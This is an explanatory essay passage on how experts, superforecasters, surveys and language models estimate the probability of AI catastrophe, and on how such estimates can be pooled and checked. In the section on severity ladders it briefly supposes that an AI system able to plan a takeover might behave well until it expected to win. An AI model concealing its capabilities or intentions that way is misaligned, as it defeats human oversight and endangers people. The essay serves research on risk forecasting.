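Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Sceptics would respond strongly if superforecasters did, but not at all if alignment researchers did. Resolving the question about alignment researchers would therefore widen the typical disagreement by about 10%. The researchers would most likely keep their views, which would make the concerned participants more worried and leave the sceptics where they are. These cruxes are also a little circular, because a superforecaster who waits for other superforecasters to update hasn't said what evidence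 would move them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, since each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project did notice, though, that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Another suggested that the sceptics could simply point to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue at length. A commenter who accepted this explanation replied that a long argument is still probably wrong if it fails to persuade people chosen for their good judgement. Scientists in other fields also often keep their views after such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said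 it was complicated.

A better explanation is that much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The sceptics could learn little about the 25th century from what happens by 2030.

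### The cruxes that have been settled

Nearly all the cruxes run until 2030, but the one about mathematics already has an answer. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 meets that description, although under the rules a panel at Open Philanthropy makes the formal decision. Few forecasters expected it so soon. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

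A surprising answer can still have little bearing on P(doom). In 2023, the median sceptic said that such a solution would mean a P(doom) of 0.12% instead of 0.10%, while the median concerned participant would have been slightly less worried with it than without it. The concerned participants also thought it less likely than the sceptics did, so the worried side had not correctly predicted faster progress.

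The crux about forecasting skill is close to being answered yes. It can't be settled until a 100-question contest in 2030, but the blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. If the answer is yes, the median sceptic's stated P(doom) would be 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and the median concerned participant's would be 26% instead of 21%.

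Nobody appears to have gone back to the 22 participants to check whether they updated as they said they would. Their stated updates are only predictions about themselves, and people may explain away an event they had expected to find alarming. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this for their own questions as the first ones settle in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat questions on its expert panel, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first repeat, on how much AI will affect society by 2040. A change in that forecast needn't mean a change in P(doom), since AI could transform society without destroying it.

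### Ladders of severity

Forecasters can also replace extinction with smaller AI disasters. In a severity ladder, they estimate the probability that AI kills at least 50 people, at least 10,000, at least a tenth of humanity, and so on up to everyone. People will live to see the questions about lower death tolls settled, so they can score those forecasts and then try to extrapolate to higher tolls.

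Suppose that over the next decade ten AI accidents kill at least 100 people each, and that events become four times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Going from 100 deaths to eight billion takes 7.9 such steps, so the chance of extinction would be 10/4^7.9, or about 0.02%, per decade. If events became only three times rarer at each step, the chance would be 0.17%, roughly ten times as high. Ten accidents would be too few to tell the two rates apart, because we would expect two or three with at least 1,000 deaths at the first rate and three or four at the second.

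The calculation's assumptions are a bigger problem than its poor data. It assumes that large disasters are bigger versions of small ones, with the same causes. That may be reasonable for faulty software in power grids, but it is doubtful for a takeover, since an AI system able to plan one might cause no trouble until it expected to win. There would then be no smaller incidents to extrapolate from. The calculation also assumes that future AI will resemble the AI behind past accidents, and that people won't respond to those accidents, though small disasters might lead governments to prevent large ones.

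The 2023 forecasts show how much depends on the last few steps before existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32% for AI killing more than 60% of people within five years and 20% for an existential catastrophe, so they thought the first would lead to the second more often than not. The sceptics gave 1% and 0.12%, a ratio of about one in eight. Many of them believed that killing the last survivors would be very hard. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every outcome that anyone will observe and still differ fivefold on the probability of existential catastrophe.

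Escalating AI disasters might not raise P(doom). One of the cruxes was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put P(doom) at 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the median if the disasters happened was 17%. The groups are too small to conclude much from the difference, but a disaster that people survive is evidence of danger and also gives them a reason to act, which could lower the risk.

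Many ladders also mix deaths with money. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would qualify, so we can learn very little from these figures about the chance of mass death.

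### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked the same people several of these questions. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

The least severe event in the forecasts was an AI-driven one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. The experts most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical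 infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and less often from transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

A single plane crash could meet the threshold of 50 deaths. The next threshold was a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million, within five years. The panel answered this and some other questions under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians.

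| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| US cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

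Rapid progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about 12 for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules.

The median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, assuming rapid progress. Experts who attributed a large share of that risk to AI thought it was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who attributed a smaller share to AI thought the other dangers were substantial in their own right.

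The cybercrime forecasts are the easiest to check, because the FBI publishes total losses every year. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. Experts saw a one-in-four chance that they would reach at least $93 billion by 2031 if AI progress was rapid, and many expected deepfakes and automated, personalised fraud to drive the increase. Losses of $70 billion would support the experts' view of AI and crime, but using that result to judge the risk of 800 million deaths would still require an explanation of how the two are connected.

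Two other questions were about politics. By the panel's measure, China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. When the question assumed nothing about progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and 5% that at least three would.

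Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts' figures were 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new EU powers due to take effect in August 2026. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because both models had already been released, which shows that even a question written to be settled can exclude an event that most people would have said it was about.

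The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100. The 2026 experts gave 10%, even when they assumed rapid progress. Four years of fast progress don't seem to have raised expert estimates, although the two groups were made up of different people and the later question specified a scenario.

Combining the two columns into one probability requires a weight for each scenario. With even weights, the experts' figure for 2100 would be about 6%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the panel's earlier work offers no reliable weights. LEAP had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events, then reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who is 60% sure of rapid progress, and expects nearly everyone to recognise it if it comes,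 could reasonably answer 95% for that scenario. The LEAP team corrected the wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast describes the worlds in which the condition is met, including whatever else tends to be true in them. Rapid progress might go together with an arms race or a failed treaty, and either could raise the risk on its own. The fivefold gap therefore doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. To choose a policy, a government needs a causal forecast, which compares two worlds that differ only in the condition and its effects.

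The two can even point in opposite directions. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and governments pass strict rules with 80% probability if it is and 20% if it isn't. Dangerous AI causes a catastrophe 30% of the time without the rules and 20% of the time with them, and safe AI never does.

- In worlds with the rules, AI is dangerous 80% of the time, so the risk is 0.8 × 20% = 16%.
- In worlds without them, AI is dangerous 20% of the time, so the risk is 0.2 × 30% = 6%.

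A forecaster who knows all this should say that P(doom) is much higher if the rules pass, because their passage is a sign of danger. But the rules themselves reduce the risk, which would be 10% if they were imposed everywhere and 15% if they were banned everywhere.

The 2023 cruxes have this ambiguity. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for P(doom) "conditional on this question resolving positively" and concluded from the discussions that most participants had taken everything into account, including what the event would reveal about the world. One concerned participant would have lowered their P(doom) to perhaps 25% after a year of 15% economic growth, because humanity would have survived the AI that produced it. This is the right way to answer for anyone who only wants to know whether to become more worried, but the answers can't show whether participants thought growth, or a regulation, would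 itself make people safer.

A forecaster can get closer to a causal answer by considering different kinds of worlds separately. In the example, she would compare worlds with and without the rules, first for dangerous AI and then for safe AI. Giving each kind its overall 50% weight then recovers the 10% and 15%. This works only if she has thought of everything that affects both the rules and the risk. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a person about but feasible for an AI forecaster. At least one company already does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. AI may find even ordinary conditional questions hard, since the institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did markedly worse on them than on plain forecasts.

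Causal forecasts are difficult to test because history happens only once. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to get around this. They can save a game and play on from the same position many times, with and without changing a single decision, to measure how often each result follows. They can then check causal forecasts against these frequencies and compare their accuracy with that of plain and conditional forecasts about the same games. They had published no results by November 2026. The method relies on forecasters losing about as much accuracy in the real world as in the game when they move from one type of question to another. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the two should differ, but nobody can replay the real world to check.

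## Comparing and combining estimates from different groups

Leaders of AI safety organisations typically put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at about 25%. AI researchers in general say 5%, with no deadline, and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at less than 0.5%. The groups answered slightly different questions, but they also disagree when they answer the same one, so the estimate depends heavily on which group is asked.

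### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute invited about 117 people working on long-term AI risk to answer two questions, and 44 did. He published their answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The first question was how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The second replaced that cause with AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

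One respondent gave about 2% to both questions and another gave 98% and 96%. Some of this spread probably arises because the outcome covers far more than extinction. A respondent who answered 20% pointed out that a future could be much better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible. Another answered 50% to the second question but said they would answer about 15% under a narrower reading.

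Some people misjudged what researchers in the field thought. Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give the first claim more than 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in that category did. A commenter on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* guessed too low, predicting a median of 6%.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The median is close to Bensinger's, but the summit question had a deadline and a narrower outcome, which should lower the answers, and it didn't require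 AI to be the cause, which should raise them. Because of these differences, the similar medians don't show that opinion has stayed the same for five years.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI safety researchers and other AI experts, emailing 1,090 people and getting 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. That is a large gap, but the safety researchers' averages for all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so it appears that only seven of them answered. Most of them had also come through the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to.

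### Who ends up answering

People who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of AI safety, so safety researchers will give high estimates in surveys even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose one computer scientist in ten has a P(doom) of 30%, the others have 3%, and the worried ones are 20 times as likely to go into AI safety. The worried ones will make up 0.1 × 20/(0.1 × 20 + 0.9), or 69%, of safety researchers. The median P(doom) will therefore be 30% among safety researchers, compared with 3% among all computer scientists.

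This selection doesn't show that the safety researchers are wrong, since some may have taken up safety work because they studied the arguments and found them strong. Field found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Perhaps people start to worry once they understand the arguments, or only people who already worry bother to read them. Selection could also lower the estimates from people at companies that build AI, since those who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to do it.

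Of the 117 people Bensinger invited, 44 responded, and at least half of those answered 20% or more to the first question. The share among everyone invited could be as low as 19% if none of the 73 people who didn't reply would have answered that high, or at least 81% if all of them would have. The one check he could make was mildly reassuring. Staff of his own institute gave much higher estimates than other people, but they weren't heavily overrepresented, making up about 15% of those invited and 19% of respondents who named an employer.

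A survey's results depend on who is invited as well as who replies. A critic of the 2026 survey estimated that the people invited to the summit represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that many had read the same memos by prominent members of the community. The organisers agreed that this effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic implied.

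Some people give lower probabilities when others will see their answers. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an earlier survey when respected colleagues would probably say 10%. The commenter had also noticed giving lower probabilities of advanced AI than usual to people who might find high ones off-putting. Another commenter had a list of about 15 published estimates of AI risk, and only three or so were higher than the survey's averages. Anonymity may explain this, though the definitions of the outcome also differed.

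Evidence of pressure from employers is harder to find. An employee of an AI company might fear that a high figure would embarrass the company, and a researcher at a safety charity might fear that a low one would make their job look pointless. Bensinger's survey reached DeepMind through a representative, but nobody gave DeepMind as their affiliation, and 17 of the 44 respondents gave none. Either nobody at DeepMind replied or those who did preferred not to say where they worked. Removing names from a spreadsheet offers limited protection in a field this small, because colleagues may recognise who wrote a comment.

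Colleagues also openly influence one another's estimates. The person who predicted a median of 6% in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* gave 4% as their own answer, and explained that this was an all-things-considered belief rather than an independent impression. An independent impression is what someone would conclude from the arguments alone, while an all-things-considered belief also takes into account what other informed people think. Deferring to colleagues is often sensible, but if ten researchers each move halfway towards a famous colleague's number, a survey of the ten will count that colleague's opinion in every answer.

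### An audience at Harvard

A survey at a public talk shows how strongly selection can affect a group's answers and how quickly those answers can change. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports matched answers from 89 people.

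Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. In the same survey, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, so the audience was probably unrepresentative even of Harvard.

Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints of the bands, which makes the change look bigger than it was because a median measured this way can only move by whole bands. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' answers shifted the most, but 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all.

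| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity made no significant difference to the answers before the event, but afterwards the people who knew least gave the highest answers. Newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, and may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. Kestin raised counterarguments, but there was no opposing speaker, and no comparison group heard a sceptic's talk, which might have lowered newcomers' answers by as much. The drop in the experts' answers came from two people out of ten.

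### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful comparison of two groups is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The superforecasters had earned that title on questions whose answers were known within about two years. Two analysts checked each prospective expert's publications and work history, and a third decided when they disagreed.

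There were 59 questions. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next they moved into mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments before giving their last answers. For dates beyond 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. It also gave prizes for written arguments that persuaded others.

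The medians below come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from a summary of the AI results that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. The experts in the first three rows specialize in the risk being estimated, while those in the last two rows come from every field.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
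| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Any catastrophe that kills at least 10% | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The superforecasters' median probabilities for 2030 were 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and 0.0001% (one in a million) for extinction. Even so, when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

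Four months of argument, with prize money on offer, changed few minds. Participants blamed the format. One said that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over far too many questions and that most of the useful persuasion was over within a couple of weeks. A better format would probably have helped somewhat, but neither side moved much in the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried experts, which avoided most of these problems.

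Participants who best predicted other people's answers, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. The median for extinction from AI was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores. Among AI experts, the median for an AI catastrophe was 12% overall and 3% in the top fifth. If people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting events, this favours the lower figures.

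Superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. This advantage may not require special insight, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so those whose views are close to a group's median will predict it well. Hadshar and the institute suggest that superforecasters may know one another's opinions, since they are a small community that has discussed forecasts for years.

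### Why the experts and superforecasters disagreed

Selection is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the groups' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Dropout may have added to the selection effect. Of those who started the tournament, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. There were also problems with recruiting the superforecasters. One participant believed the institute had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster, and he remembered a teammate who said that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world.

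The background material could have influenced both groups. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant whose figure was 22% suspected that many people had treated the best-known estimates, around 10%, as the most alarmist position available and hadn't wanted to go higher. But superforecasters read the same list and ended up at 0.38%, so the list could explain the gap between the groups only if experts were much more easily swayed.

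Each group also had knowledge that the other lacked. McCluskey found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as the same hype that had come to nothing before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. But someone who knows how to train a language model doesn't necessarily know how armies would respond to an AI attack, or whether a virus would reach the last villages in Papua New Guinea. Several teams doubted extinction for practical reasons like these. Those reasons can't explain most of the gap, because experts also thought a catastrophe that killed only a tenth of humanity was more than five times as likely as superforecasters did.

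As the nuclear row of the table shows, superforecasters and nuclear experts disagreed about extinction by almost the same factor as superforecasters and AI experts. An explanation that concerns only AI does not easily explain this. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a general difference in how people handle tiny probabilities, or a tendency of specialists to worry about their own subject. Most people quote percentage points, which make a similar ratio look like a large disagreement about AI and a trivial one about nuclear war.

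The superforecasters may have given lower probabilities because they expected powerful AI to arrive later than the experts did. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 superforecasters and about 23 experts for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070. The superforecasters said 1%, more than four times the 0.225% that the same subgroup had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. The experts went from 2% to 6%. But the follow-up question, as Hadshar and the institute quote it, wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI. Both new answers match the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, so the increases may have little to do with AGI.

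The answers for a later date are more informative because only the deadline changed. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 and experts gave 7%. The experts' figure was six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but only a little over twice theirs for 2200. Superforecasters seem to place much of the danger between 2100 and 2200, as the sceptics did in 2023. Timing and selection are the best-supported explanations for the gap, but the data don't show how much of it each accounts for.

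### Asking language models

Researchers can now also put these questions to AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September. AIRO reports the median forecast of the highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one model from each family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the process repeats every week.

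The institute had asked its expert panel about the same events a few months earlier. These overall figures do not assume slow or rapid progress.

| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | AIRO, September 2026 | Expert panel, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
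| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 were about three times as high as the experts'. The estimates also varied between models, with Claude Opus 5 giving 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. Each model's estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when it assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the upper quartile of its own forecast.

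In November 2026, Kauk instead asked 241 models without web access the basic AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, and averaged five answers from each. The median of these averages was 10%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. AI researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the bottom of the price range to 13% at the top. Estimates from newer models were closer together but no higher. Telling a model to reason for longer hardly changed its best guess but raised the upper end of its plausible range. Price is a rough guide to capability, so greater capability may explain the higher estimates, but expensive models also differ from cheap ones in who trained them and how.

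AIRO's 12.3% is for a mass killing by 2100, while the 10% from Kauk's models is for extinction or disempowerment at any time. Good forecasts of such different events should give such similar probabilities only by coincidence.

The models also learned from much the same text. Of the explanations Kauk collected, 18% mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like, and he thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the companies' training. AIRO's models can look up earlier forecasts while they work. Their estimate of 12.3% is almost exactly the 12% that AI experts gave the same event in the 2022 tournament. That may be chance, but the two figures can't be treated as independent.

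Averaging many similar forecasters achieves very little. On 568 ordinary questions with known answers, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, although three different companies built them. If n forecasters make equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With r at 0.77, four models are worth 1.2 independent ones and 241 models are worth 1.3. The correlation may be different for newer models or for questions about extinction. But so long as it stays anywhere near that level, the narrow range of Kauk's answers says almost nothing about how close 10% is to the truth.

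### Turning several numbers into one

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. Suppose five people answer exactly the same question about AI catastrophe with 0.01%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 95%. There are three common ways to pool them.

- The mean is (0.01 + 10 + 20 + 50 + 95)/5, or 35%.
- The median is the middle answer, 20%.
- The geometric mean of odds is about 12%. To calculate it, turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0001, 0.111, 0.25, 1 and 19. Their product is 0.0000528 and its fifth root is 0.139. Turning that back into a probability gives 0.139/1.139, or 12%.

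The highest result is nearly three times the lowest, although nobody made an arithmetic mistake. The next table shows what happens when one of the five people changes their answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.01% becomes 1% | 35% | 20% | 26% |
| 0.01% becomes one in a million | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.01% becomes zero | 35% | 20% | 0% |
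| 95% becomes 99.9% | 36% | 20% | 24% |

The mean suits someone who believes that one of the five answers is right but has no idea which, because it gives each a one-in-five chance. Changing the lowest answer from one in 10,000 to one in a million barely affects the mean. The two highest answers supply 145 of the 175 percentage points in the total, so a couple of very worried people can dominate the mean of a small group.

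The median treats each answer as a vote for a higher or lower number. That makes sense if some extreme answers are jokes or typing errors. The tournament did have careless answers, including forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. But the median is the same whether the most worried person says 21% or 99%, so it loses information if that person knows something the others don't.

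The geometric mean treats each person's odds as a noisy estimate of the same quantity, with errors that multiply. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 91%, since both multiply the odds by about ten. An advantage is that when new evidence changes everyone's odds by the same factor, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. If all five people learn something that doubles their odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean rises to 22% either way. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities comes to 43% if they update first, but 52% if they pool first.

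The geometric mean has a serious weakness for P(doom) because it is most sensitive to very small probabilities, which people state least reliably, as the college graduates' answers in percentages and in odds showed. One person who says 0.01% to mean "basically no" can greatly lower the group's estimate, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero regardless of the other answers.

All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest answers, but the right answer can lie outside that range. Suppose five people start at 10%, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their credence to 20%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 2.25. Someone who had all five would multiply the starting odds of 1/9 by 2.25⁵ and reach 86.5%, while all three rules would give 20%. If the five people had all read the same essay instead, 20% would be right. To pool well, an analyst has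 to know how much people's evidence overlaps, and nobody has measured that for AI risk.

Pooling estimates across groups also requires deciding how much weight to give each group. The mean was 34% at the 2026 summit, 50.5% in the Harvard audience before the talk, and 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered the basic AI Impacts question in 2023. Averaging over all 1,469 people gives 19%, because 1,321 of them come from AI Impacts, while averaging the three group means gives 34%. Neither weighting is based on who is likely to be right, and a fourth survey would change both results.

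Sometimes it is better not to pool estimates, because an average of answers to different questions has no meaning. The difference between the questions can be hard to spot. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 24 AI risks that Axios reported, 272 experts gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even assuming practical precautions. The institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by that year at 0.3%. But the study's threshold included purely financial losses, while the panel's required about 800 million deaths, so the average of the two estimates would not be the probability of either outcome.

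A pooled number can also hide disagreement within a group. If half of the group says 1% and the other half says 90%, the mean is 45.5%, which nobody in the group believes. A government might reasonably act differently depending on which half it trusted, so it would learn more from the two figures and the reasons behind them than from the mean.

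## Checking calibration without the outcome

Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so when half of a group says 1% and the other half says 90%, analysts compare the two halves' records on related questions, such as how quickly AI would improve. So far, people's accuracy on those questions has been almost unrelated to how worried they are.

### How many questions a record needs

Julia gives 1% to every claim in a long series of unrelated claims, Karl gives 5% to every one, and 1% of them really do come true. Each time a claim proves false, Julia's logarithmic score beats Karl's by ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.0412. Each time one comes true, she loses ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.609, to him. Her average gain per question is

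0.99 × 0.0412 − 0.01 × 1.609 = 0.0247.

Julia's lead over Karl is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. A lead of x nats means the actual outcomes were e^x times as probable under her forecasts as under his. She needs a lead of ln 20, or about 3 nats, for evidence of 20 to 1 in her favour, which takes about 121 questions. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of forecasts, assuming the lower forecast is the true rate.

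| Rival forecasts | Average gain per question (nats) | Independent questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 0.368 | 8 |
| 1% and 10% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 1% and 5% | 0.025 | 121 |
| 0.38% and 3% | 0.019 | 160 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.007 | 445 |

The fourth row uses the median probabilities of extinction from AI that superforecasters and AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament.

Even 121 questions might not be enough, because Julia's lead depends on one or two rare events. If none or one of the claims comes true, she reaches 20 to 1. If two do, her lead falls to about 5 to 1, and if four do, Karl leads by 5 to 1. Even if her forecasts are exactly right, she has about a one-in-three chance of falling short of 20 to 1.

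The questions also have to be independent. The answers to a hundred questions about AI test scores could all depend on whether one training method keeps working, in which case they would provide little more evidence about calibration than one question.

### What survival can show

Extinction is a single question that people can only ever score as "no", because nobody would be left to score a "yes". Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a true extinction risk of 5% a year, where one forecaster says 1% a year and another says 5%. After 20 years, about 358 planets still have people on them, and on each of those the record favors the 1% forecaster by a likelihood ratio of (0.99/0.95)^20, or about 2.3. The 5% forecaster gave the correct risk on every planet but is ahead only on the 642 or so where everyone has died.

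The survivors' 2.3 is still legitimate evidence, because planets with a 1% risk survive more often than planets with a 5% risk, but it is weak and builds up slowly. Survivors would need 73 years of annual forecasts before the evidence favoured 1% a year over 5% by 20 to 1, and 331 years before it favoured 0.1% over 1% by the same odds.

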